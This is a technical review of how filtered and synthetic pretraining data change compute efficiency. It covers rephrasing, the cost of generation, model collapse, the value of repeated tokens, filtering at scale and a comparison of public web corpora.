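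These gains depend heavily on the test. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points, but every synthetic format did worse than DataComp-LM on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, since many benchmarks resemble training text written as questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues got their best benchmark scores with 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, while Kang and colleagues got the lowest loss on ordinary prose with 30 percent. The choice of measure probably also explains this difference, because practice with questions helps on question-based benchmarks, but training on too little ordinary prose raises loss on that kind of text.

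### A possible plateau

A generator can write any number of questions, but adding more may not keep helping. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, using SynthLLM. This method selects web documents about mathematics, extracts the main concepts, and combines concepts from different documents into new questions. For example, it might combine probability from one document with geometry from another to produce a question about the chance that a random point falls inside a circle. A language model then writes the answers.

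They trained existing Llama models further on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens, and measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of maths problems. They fitted the formula

L(D) = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E,

where L is the error rate, D is the number of synthetic tokens, and E is the error that remains however many tokens are added. The new term, Dₗ, stands for what the model had already learned about mathematics before this training.

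For the 8-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts 73.2 percent accuracy at 10 billion tokens, 81.6 percent at 300 billion and 82.6 percent at a trillion. Qin and colleagues conclude that gains flatten near 300 billion tokens. But that is 67 times as much text as they used, so the location of the plateau is very uncertain. The estimate also applies only to one subject, one benchmark and models that had already finished pretraining. The experiment gives no compute multiplier because they did not measure how much natural text would have produced the same accuracy.

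### Adding the cost of generation

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters reaches some loss after 500 billion tokens of natural text. That takes 6 × 10⁹ × 500 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If one third of the training tokens are instead rephrased text, the model reaches the same loss after 100 billion tokens, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 5× saving.

The mixture contains 33 billion tokens that a generator had to write. A generator with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 × 10⁹ FLOP for each token it writes and the same for each token of the source page that it reads. If the pages are as long as the rewrites, generation takes 33 × 10⁹ × 28 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the training run itself. The total is 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the saving drops to 2×. If the saving from training alone is m, the baseline takes C, generation takes G, and R training runs share the text, the multiplier is

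C / (C/m + G/R).

| Generator | Runs that use the text | Generation per run (FLOP) | Total per run (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.0× |
| 7 billion parameters | 10 | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3× |
| 7 billion parameters | 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.9× |
| 1 billion parameters | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.1× |

Reading can take even more compute than this. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which studies rephrasing each document many times, the original pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708.

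The same estimate for Nemotron-CC is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, because the 12-billion-parameter generator read about 2.7 trillion tokens and wrote 1.9 trillion. That is more than twice the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, but 15 percent of the compute needed to train it on 15 trillion.

Counting operations also understates the chip time that generation takes. A generator writes one token at a time and uses chips less efficiently than training does. Niklaus and colleagues generated about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 chip with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, or 3 × 10¹³ operations per second for the writing. The mid-sized DataComp-LM training run performed about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ per chip. Even if reading the pages doubles the operations for generation, each operation takes about seven times as much chip time as in training. At that rate, the single run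 in the first row would take more than twice the chip time of training on natural text alone, and the saving over ten runs would fall from 4.3× to 2.4×.

The size of the generator therefore matters a great deal, and large generators seem unnecessary. Niklaus and colleagues found that text from a generator with 1 billion parameters was about as good as text from one with 27 billion. In DatologyAI's tests, improvements levelled off above 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. Niklaus and colleagues used a small generator to produce a corpus of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. REWIRE, an earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 chip-hours.

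### Saving data instead of compute

Some synthetic data is meant to make up for a shortage of text, which it can do without saving any compute. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, imitated a shortage by giving each model only a tenth of the text it would need for efficient training. Their method, SynPro, uses generators with 1 billion parameters to rephrase and reformat the available pages. They train the generators by reinforcement learning, which rewards rewrites that read well, stay faithful to their source and help the model that trains on them. Whenever that model stops improving, they update the generators and produce a new set of rewrites.

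A model with 400 million parameters had 0.8 billion tokens of real text. Repeating that text until the model stopped improving gave the same accuracy as a single pass over 6.6 billion tokens of fresh text. With SynPro's synthetic data, the model matched a single pass over 34.1 billion fresh tokens, 5.2 times as many. The gain was 3.7× at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4× at 2 billion. It reached 8.6× when the 400-million-parameter model had a little more real text.

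However, the model trained on 48.0 billion tokens, counting repeats and rewrites, to match training on 34.1 billion fresh tokens. The table gives the compute in chip-hours. The last row is an estimate that assumes pretraining time is proportional to the number of tokens.

| Chip-hours | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generators | 26 | 29 |
| Writing the text | 33 | 89 |
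| Pretraining | 162 | 496 |
| Total | 221 | 614 |
| Matching the result with fresh text | about 115 | about 501 |

Compared with training on fresh text, SynPro's compute multipliers are about 0.5 and 0.8. Generation takes a smaller share of total compute for the larger model, so the relative overhead should shrink with model size. A developer with plenty of good text would waste compute by using SynPro, but one who has run out may have no alternative, because further repetition had stopped helping.

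### Should most of the compute go to data?

Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, argues that projects building open models should spend 80 percent or more of their compute on data work. The argument rests on reported savings of 6× to 9×. A longer blog post that makes the same case, *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), gives the break-even point. If better data cuts training compute by a factor m, data work can take up to

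1 − 1/m

of the total before the project spends more than it would have without it. For m = 6 that is 83 percent, and for m = 9 it is 89 percent.

At break-even, data work uses up the whole saving. If a project spends a share a of its compute on data, its overall multiplier is m(1 − a). With m = 6 and a = 0.8, that is only 1.2×. A high multiplier also does not show that data work needs a lot of compute. By the post's estimate, the whole FineWeb project, including all experiments, used about 80,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent of a 5-million-hour training run. The case for spending 80 percent of compute on data depends on how much the multiplier would rise with more spending, and neither version of the argument includes a measurement of that.

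The savings of 6× to 9× also come from comparisons with weak baselines, such as an older corpus for FineWeb-Edu and RedPajama for BeyondWeb. The break-even share is 63 percent for BeyondWeb's 2.7× saving over Nvidia's synthetic text and 26 percent for the 1.35× saving that Reflection AI measured for its new filter.

The stronger part of the argument is that developers can reuse a corpus for several generations of models, whereas a newer model usually replaces a finished one within a year. Some developers already use a lot of compute to generate data. According to the post, Arcee AI used more than a million chip-hours to generate over 8 trillion tokens for its Trinity models, almost half of their training text.

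### Who pays for the teacher?

All these totals leave out the compute used to train the generator. Llama 3 8B, which is about the size of the generator in the worked example, took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is 240 times the compute of the example's natural-text run, so if it were all counted toward a single small model, it would far exceed the compute saved by the 5× reduction.

Whether to count the compute used to train the generator depends on the question. A developer choosing between natural and synthetic text can ignore it if a suitable generator is free to download, because that training has already been done. Someone measuring how efficiently the whole field turns compute into ability should count it, but divide it among all the generator's uses, including answering users' questions.

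Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation, a method closely related to training on synthetic data, saves compute. A small model called the student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The teacher plays the same role as a generator, though it writes no text. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. If the teacher already exists, or will train many students, distillation takes less compute than ordinary training, up to a limit that grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training uses compute more efficiently.

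### Catching up with a stronger model

A developer behind the frontier can save compute by training on text from a stronger model. That model was trained on trillions of tokens of mixed quality, and its answers contain part of what it learned in a more compact form. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so this method reduces the compute needed to reach the existing frontier but not the compute needed to move beyond it. Forecasts that count these savings as general progress will overestimate how fast the best models improve.

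Busbridge and colleagues' results fit this account. Distillation brings the student to a given loss sooner, but given enough data or compute, it cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training. Beyond some point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

But part of the gain from synthetic text does not depend on a stronger teacher. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' students ended up better than their teachers. Niklaus and colleagues trained a model with 6.2 billion parameters on rewrites from a generator with only 1 billion, and it scored 16.9, almost the same as the 17.1 it got with a 12-billion-parameter generator. Yu and Xiong replaced their generator with one made from their own 400-million-parameter model, trained on the same scarce text. The gain fell only from 5.2× to 4.8×, although stronger models still helped to score the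 rewrites. A leading developer could rephrase its own pages in this way. In maths and programming, the developer can go further, because a program can often check generated answers so that only the correct ones are kept.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's output could also make later models worse. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. One cause is the loss of rare material. Suppose one document in a thousand is about lacemaking, and each new model trains only on a thousand documents sampled from the previous model. The first sample has a 37 percent chance of containing nothing about lacemaking, and if that happens, no later model can learn the subject. Errors and verbal habits can also build up from one model to the next.

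Kang and colleagues summarise later work by Dohmatob and colleagues that found harm much sooner. In one analysis, a single round of training on synthetic text raised the loss sharply. In another, a small model trained on children's stories got worse when as little as 1 percent of the text was synthetic. Kang and colleagues reply that the theory behind these results uses highly simplified models and that the language experiments were narrow.

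In their own runs, rephrased text caused no such decline, and mixing it with natural text lowered the loss. Textbook-style text did raise the loss, especially in small runs, much as the theory predicts. The difference makes sense if collapse comes from losing variety, because a rephrased page keeps the subject of the original, while a synthetic textbook covers whatever the model that wrote it tends to write about.

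Variety can also disappear within a single round. When Niklaus and colleagues prompted Qwen3, an Alibaba model, to write 10,000 maths problems, 7,619 began in exactly the same way. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, produced sloppier text, with a complete solution in only 68 percent of the outputs they examined, yet models trained on that text scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the text's greater variety, though SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text.

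Yu and Xiong tested whether rewarding faithfulness prevents the loss of variety. They sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning, and 99 percent of SynPro's rewrites stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 42 percent for the untrained generator. The rewrites were still somewhat more predictable than the original pages, so some variety was lost.

None of these replies tests many rounds of training on synthetic text at scale, since Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on it. Developers may run that experiment unintentionally, because new web crawls contain more and more model-written text. The DataComp-LM team left out recent pages, but a developer who needs current information can't do that.

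## Does the benefit of better data shrink as models grow?

Strict filters discard nearly all web text. What remains is enough for a small model, but a very large one may need more tokens. Its developer must then repeat the filtered text or add lower-quality text, and either choice reduces the compute that filtering saves. The problem is growing because the supply of web text increases by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute roughly quadruples each year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

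DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus from DataComp-LM, has 3.8 trillion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 1 trillion parameters would take about 20 trillion tokens, or 20 / 3.8 ≈ 5.3 passes through the corpus, and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers already train at this scale. Mohri and colleagues, using a 2025 figure, put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

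Over five epochs, a model sees some text more than five times, because the corpus itself contains copies. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-copies made up 33 percent of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

Whether a saving shrinks with scale depends on the shapes of the two loss curves. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C as

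L = E + aC^(−b),

where E is the floor, a sets the height of the curve above it, and b sets the steepness. If corpora A and B have the same E and b, the compute multiplier of B is (a_A/a_B)^(1/b), which is the same at every C. This is a parallel shift: on a log scale, the two curves of loss above the floor run side by side.

If corpus B's curve is steeper than A's, the multiplier grows in proportion to C^(b_B/b_A − 1). If b_B is 10 percent larger than b_A, a saving of 2× at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes 8× at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Transformer's advantage over older designs also grew with compute. The multiplier shrinks when corpus B runs out of fresh text, because B's curve flattens while A's keeps falling. After the curves cross, the multiplier is below 1.

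### What is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its value each time the model trains on it again. This gives an effective number of tokens

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

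where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the number of tokens trained on, so repeated text is nearly as good as new text. However large R becomes, D′ never exceeds 16U.

The table applies the formula to DCLM-Baseline. The last column starts with the DCLM classifier's estimated 2.6× saving, on the assumption that the unfiltered text needs no repetition.

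| Epochs | Training tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Remaining multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 2.6× |
| 4 | 15.2 trillion | 14.1 trillion | 2.4× |
| 5.3 | 20 trillion | 17.9 trillion | 2.3× |
| 10 | 38 trillion | 29.5 trillion | 2.0× |
| 16 | 61 trillion | 39.8 trillion | 1.7× |
| 40 | 152 trillion | 56.6 trillion | 1.0× |

The first few rows fit the experiments well. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion. The last row is too optimistic because, in the formula, extra epochs can never raise the loss. In practice, a model that repeats its text too often starts to memorise it, and held-out loss rises.

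A newer estimate is less favourable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on both repeated and fresh text, so they could read the value of repetition from actual runs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 epochs. The 16 trillion repeated tokens in the trillion-parameter run would then be worth only about 8 trillion fresh ones, compared with 14 trillion by the older formula. Chai and Xiong kept the same training settings throughout, however, and other settings can make repetition less harmful.

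They also explain why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. The fixed corpus is the more realistic case for the largest models, because the web is growing much more slowly than they are.

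Repetition does less harm when only part of the text repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments that mixed a scarce kind of text with plenty of fresh general text. The scarce text could be repeated 15 to 20 times before the models' loss on it began to rise. Larger models started to memorise it sooner but still reached a lower loss. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best number of repetitions depends only mildly on model size.

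### Looser filters for larger budgets

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the right filter depends on how much compute the developer has. Their models match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter called LAION keeps the 10% whose captions fit the images best. After 128 million training examples, the filtered data gave 7.5 points higher average accuracy on 18 tasks than the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, the model using filtered data had trained on each pair more than 30 times.

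To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues started from the formula

y = an^b + d,

where y is the error after n examples and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls, so they use it as a measure of how useful the data is. They then assumed that b halves after a certain number of repeats, τ:

b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ).

They sorted the pairs into tenths by quality. The best tenth had b = −0.18 and the fourth-best had b = −0.10. If τ were 4, the best tenth's b would weaken to −0.15, −0.13, −0.11 and −0.09 on the second to fifth passes. A first pass over the fourth-best tenth would then lower the error faster than a fifth pass over the best. In their fitted curves, the best tenth also fell behind after about four passes.

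On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Goyal and colleagues' formula predicts that the top 10 percent of image-caption pairs works best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent for longer runs. The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to text. The image models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so more data provides far more comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that a larger pool would delay the point at which less selective data becomes the better choice.

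The same pattern appears in language models. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with the DCLM classifier and mixed the best ones with unfiltered text. The top 5 percent worked best for runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10 percent for longer runs. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent, which contained just 26 million tokens. They measured loss on the documents used to train the classifier, so the looser filter eventually did better even on the kind of text the classifier selects.

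Small experiments can hide this effect. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, trained models with 850 million parameters on two mixtures, one that included the best 5 percent of pages 16 times and one that included them 10 times. The two models did equally well early in training, but the one with more repetition ended with a higher loss. An ordinary scaling curve fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters also predicted too low a loss for larger models trained on repeated text. A developer who used such a curve would overestimate the saving from a strict filter.

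### Repeating good text or adding worse text

DCLM-Baseline is the top tenth of a larger corpus that was filtered only with the RefinedWeb rules. Fang and colleagues compared ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline with one epoch on the larger corpus, using the same number of training tokens. Training on DCLM-Baseline produced better models at several compute budgets, but only when the researchers increased the weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents.

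The table gives core scores for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. Runs with more epochs use fewer unique tokens.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the score lost by training for ten epochs. The remaining gap of 2.7 points is equivalent to about a 1.9× difference in compute, if the core score rises by 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, as it did in smaller DataComp-LM runs. Training for ten epochs therefore cancelled most of the compute saving from the classifier.

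This test had two unique tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the full 3.8 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 1.9 trillion parameters trained on 38 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the result holds at that size, strict filtering would still save compute in a run close to the largest of 2025. But that run would be over 20,000 times as large as the one in the table.

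The small corpus lost its advantage when it had too few unique tokens for the size of the model. The number of useful repeats fell when the model was made larger without adding tokens, and rose with more training tokens per parameter. Fang and colleagues expect that if text becomes much scarcer than compute, a few epochs on the larger corpus will work better than many on the smaller one.

A developer can also repeat the best pages more often than the rest. In one test, Fang and colleagues took 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with its natural duplicates and made several training sets of 138 billion tokens. Keeping the duplicates as they were gave a core score of 34.1. Including up to five copies of each page, depending on its quality, raised the score to 41.2.

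Better filters can also find more good text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a filter that selects about a tenth of the pages in the second-best tier of a web corpus. Models trained on those pages had 13.7 percent lower loss on two coding benchmarks than models trained on the unfiltered top tier. They did better at every compute budget tested, so the discarded tiers may hold a lot of useful text.

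### Is it best not to filter at all?

Mohri and colleagues tested whether a model trained with enough compute needs filtered data. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Each sample stood in for the whole web, so that small models would run out of text, as giant models might on the real web. They tuned the weight decay and the length of training, then compared the lowest loss each dataset could give regardless of compute. They averaged the loss over two web corpora and one corpus of synthetic textbooks and stories.

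The experiment on the smallest sample compared unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Three were each filtered with a single rule, one with all the RefinedWeb rules, and one with the full DCLM-Baseline process.

With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For the 15-million-parameter model, it was still worse than the first four filters after 100 billion training tokens. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave better results than all five filters. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

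Because the DCLM process left only about 14 million tokens of this sample, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The unfiltered text still gave better results.

They then added two kinds of junk: random strings of 10,000 made-up words, and extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts of up to eight times the original sample. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. The damage from random strings shrank as models grew. Shuffled pages even lowered the loss of models with 330 million parameters trained on at least 11 billion tokens, except at the largest amount. A shuffled page still contains information about which words appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

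They argue that a large model has room to learn the patterns in bad text without disturbing what it has learned from good text, while a small model has to sacrifice one for the other. They prove this for a simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. False statements are more dangerous than junk, because if the training data often includes the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France, the model will learn the error. In a small check of web pages related to MMLU questions, however, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

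Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for unfiltered text from the whole web to become better training data than filtered text. They first measured how long a model had to train on smaller samples before it did better on unfiltered text than on text that passed the RefinedWeb rules. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on a sample of 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion, and ten on 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. They then fitted the compute at this crossing point against sample size twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both fits put the crossing for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite and ten times the 10²⁹ FLOP that one forecast expects by 2030.

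The projection extrapolates very far, since the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample tested. The 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing on that sample at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly nine orders of magnitude below the projected 10³⁰ FLOP. Each fit also uses only one point per model size. The two fits agree on compute but imply very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs on the pool, while four epochs means a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

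Developers may also have reason to loosen their filters long before 10³⁰ FLOP. The projection compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, which would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the pool. DCLM-Baseline is about an eighth of that size, so developers would have to repeat it heavily much sooner. However, the projection relies on loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues showed that a strict filter can improve benchmark scores while making loss worse. Mohri and colleagues did find trends similar to those in loss on three easy benchmarks, but those results were noisy.

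### Evidence that the gains persist

When good text is plentiful, the advantage of a better corpus seems to last as models grow. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a corpus at several model sizes. They used a correlation, which equals 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well small models' scores predicted those of models with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the small model | Training compute (FLOP) | Correlation with results at 6.9 billion |
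|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.982 |

The large runs used 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the better corpora mostly stayed better over a 285-fold increase in compute. The correlations do not show whether the compute multiplier stayed the same, because the differences between corpora could all shrink without changing the ranking.

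The experiment also avoided any shortage of text. At every size, Li and colleagues provided about 57 raw tokens for each training token, so a filter could discard 98 percent of the raw text and still leave enough for a single epoch. At the same ratio, a run of 20 trillion tokens would need 1,140 trillion raw tokens, almost five times the whole pool. Goyal and Mohri each kept the pool fixed while compute grew, which explains how their results can be consistent with Li's.

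One would expect a parallel shift if better text simply counted as more text. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added controlled amounts of noise to training data and fitted a loss formula with a term for quality. They found that loss changed predictably with quality and that the effective amount of data fell more slowly than quality did. But artificial noise is much simpler than the many differences between real web pages.

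### Can selection make the curve steeper?

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that choosing examples well can improve the slope of the scaling curve. They first analysed a perceptron, a simple program that learns a boundary between two classes. With random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Progress slows because most new examples lie far from the boundary and add little information. If the perceptron trains only on the hardest examples, which lie close to the boundary, the error can fall exponentially.

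The exponential fall lasts only if selection becomes stricter as the pool grows. If the fraction kept is fixed, for example at the hardest 20 percent, the error soon returns to the 1/n rate, and the remaining benefit is a parallel shift. Sorscher and colleagues also found that hard examples help only when data is plentiful. When data is scarce, easy examples work better because the model can learn the basic pattern from them. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same dependence on the amount of data, and in some of them error fell faster than the usual power law.

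If a developer filters more strictly as the training set grows, the pool of examples to select from must grow much faster than the training set. Suppose a developer gets 1 million examples by keeping 50 percent of a pool of 2 million. Getting 10 million examples by keeping only 10 percent would require a pool of 100 million. But for large language models, the pool is the web, which is growing more slowly than the number of tokens needed for training.

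The method also needs a very good measure of which examples matter. Most of the measures that Sorscher and colleagues tried worked poorly on ImageNet. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. No study described here has shown that filtering web text gives a language model a curve that stays steeper.

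### Limited text and unlimited compute

If repetition limits the value of a small, clean corpus, a training method that handles repetition better should keep strict filters useful for longer. Kim and colleagues looked for such methods by training models on only 200 million tokens of DCLM text, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, loss eventually rose when they added epochs or parameters. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The best model trained with ordinary settings reached 3.75.

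Training several models separately and combining their predictions, a method called ensembling, lowered the estimated limit further, to 3.17. An ordinary recipe, even with its epochs and model size tuned, would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. Ensembling saves data but uses much more compute. The 5.17 figure also extrapolates to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. A single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

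Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss curves for all three recipes fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and had similar floors. This implies that the better recipe always needs about a fifth as much text to reach the same loss. If this held for trillions of tokens, DCLM-Baseline would match a corpus of almost 20 trillion. The point at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text would also move, although unfiltered text might benefit from the same methods.

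### Where synthetic data might change the result

The experiments by Goyal, Fang, Mohri, Li and Sorscher selected examples from an existing pool, so they do not measure whether the savings from synthetic data shrink with scale. A developer who rewrites good pages in new forms might avoid both heavy repetition and low-quality text.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that if large models benefit from useful information in unfiltered pages, synthetic text would only postpone the point at which including those pages helps. If the pages mainly help by preventing memorisation, synthetic text might do that better, and unfiltered text might never be the better choice. Kim and colleagues found further evidence that generated text can help without a stronger teacher. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated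 text. The new model had a clearly lower loss than the first.

Rewriting may still have a limit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fits a formula in which extra training on a fixed corpus lowers loss towards a minimum that depends on the size of the model and the amount of original text. Near that minimum, more compute spent on the same text barely lowers loss, so the developer needs a larger model or new source material.

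## How fast have public training datasets improved?

Developers have released many large public corpora since 2019. Because anyone can train on them, they are the best available record of progress in data research. This record implies that better data made training about 1.5 to 2.5 times as efficient each year, depending on the corpora and benchmarks chosen. Much of the improvement came in 2024.

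### The main corpora

The table lists the main releases. Token counts depend slightly on the tokenizer. The gains in points cannot be added because they come from different benchmarks. The last row is *UberWeb* (2026), a multilingual corpus that the data-curation company DatologyAI built from public text.

| Year | Corpus | Tokens | What was new | Result against an earlier corpus | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
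| 2019 | OpenWebText | 9 billion | Pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | – | – |
| 2020 | C4 | 172 billion | Simple cleaning rules for a whole web crawl | – | – |
| 2020 | The Pile | 340 billion | 22 sources, including papers, code and legal opinions | Below OpenWebText | Patel and Han |
| 2023 | RefinedWeb | 500 billion | Better text extraction and stricter deduplication | 1.6–2.7 points above C4 | Li and colleagues |
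| 2024 | Dolma | 3 trillion | Much larger size, with filters for toxic text | 1.6–2.7 points below RefinedWeb | Li and colleagues |
| 2024 | FineWeb | 15 trillion | Text from 96 crawls, with rules chosen by training test models | Above RefinedWeb | Penedo and colleagues |
| 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | Classifier for educational value | About 2 percent above FineWeb | Penedo and colleagues |
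| 2024 | DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | Classifier trained on instructions and simple explanations | 3.8 points above FineWeb-Edu | Su and colleagues |
| 2024 | Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | Several classifiers combined, plus 1.9 trillion generated tokens | 0.8 points above DCLM-Baseline (3.1 for its best part) | Su and colleagues |
| 2025 | Ultra-FineWeb | 1 trillion (English) | Classifier examples chosen by test training | 1.3 points above FineWeb-Edu | Wang and colleagues |
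| 2026 | FLUX | 50 billion from one crawl | Cleaning that keeps more usable text | 1.5× compute saving over DCLM-Baseline | *FLUX* |
| 2026 | UberWeb | 20 trillion | Separate processing for 13 languages besides English | 17 percent above earlier corpora on tests in those languages | *UberWeb* |

### Nvidia's comparison at equal compute

In the cleanest comparison of recent corpora, Su and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, using about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP per model. In every run, the corpus being tested supplied 73 percent of the text, and the same mix of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia supplied the rest. The corpora tested included the full Nemotron-CC and its highest-quality subset, which has 1.1 trillion tokens, almost half of them synthetic.

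| Corpus | Average of ten tasks | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 57.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 57.0 | 53.4 | 44.1 | 59.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 59.7 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 60.8 |

Two tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, account for more than half of the gain from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline, and more than half of the gain from DCLM-Baseline to the best part of Nemotron-CC. On the other eight tests, each step adds only 1.7 points. The text Nvidia generated for Nemotron-CC includes multiple-choice questions, so some of Nemotron-CC's gain may come from training on that format.

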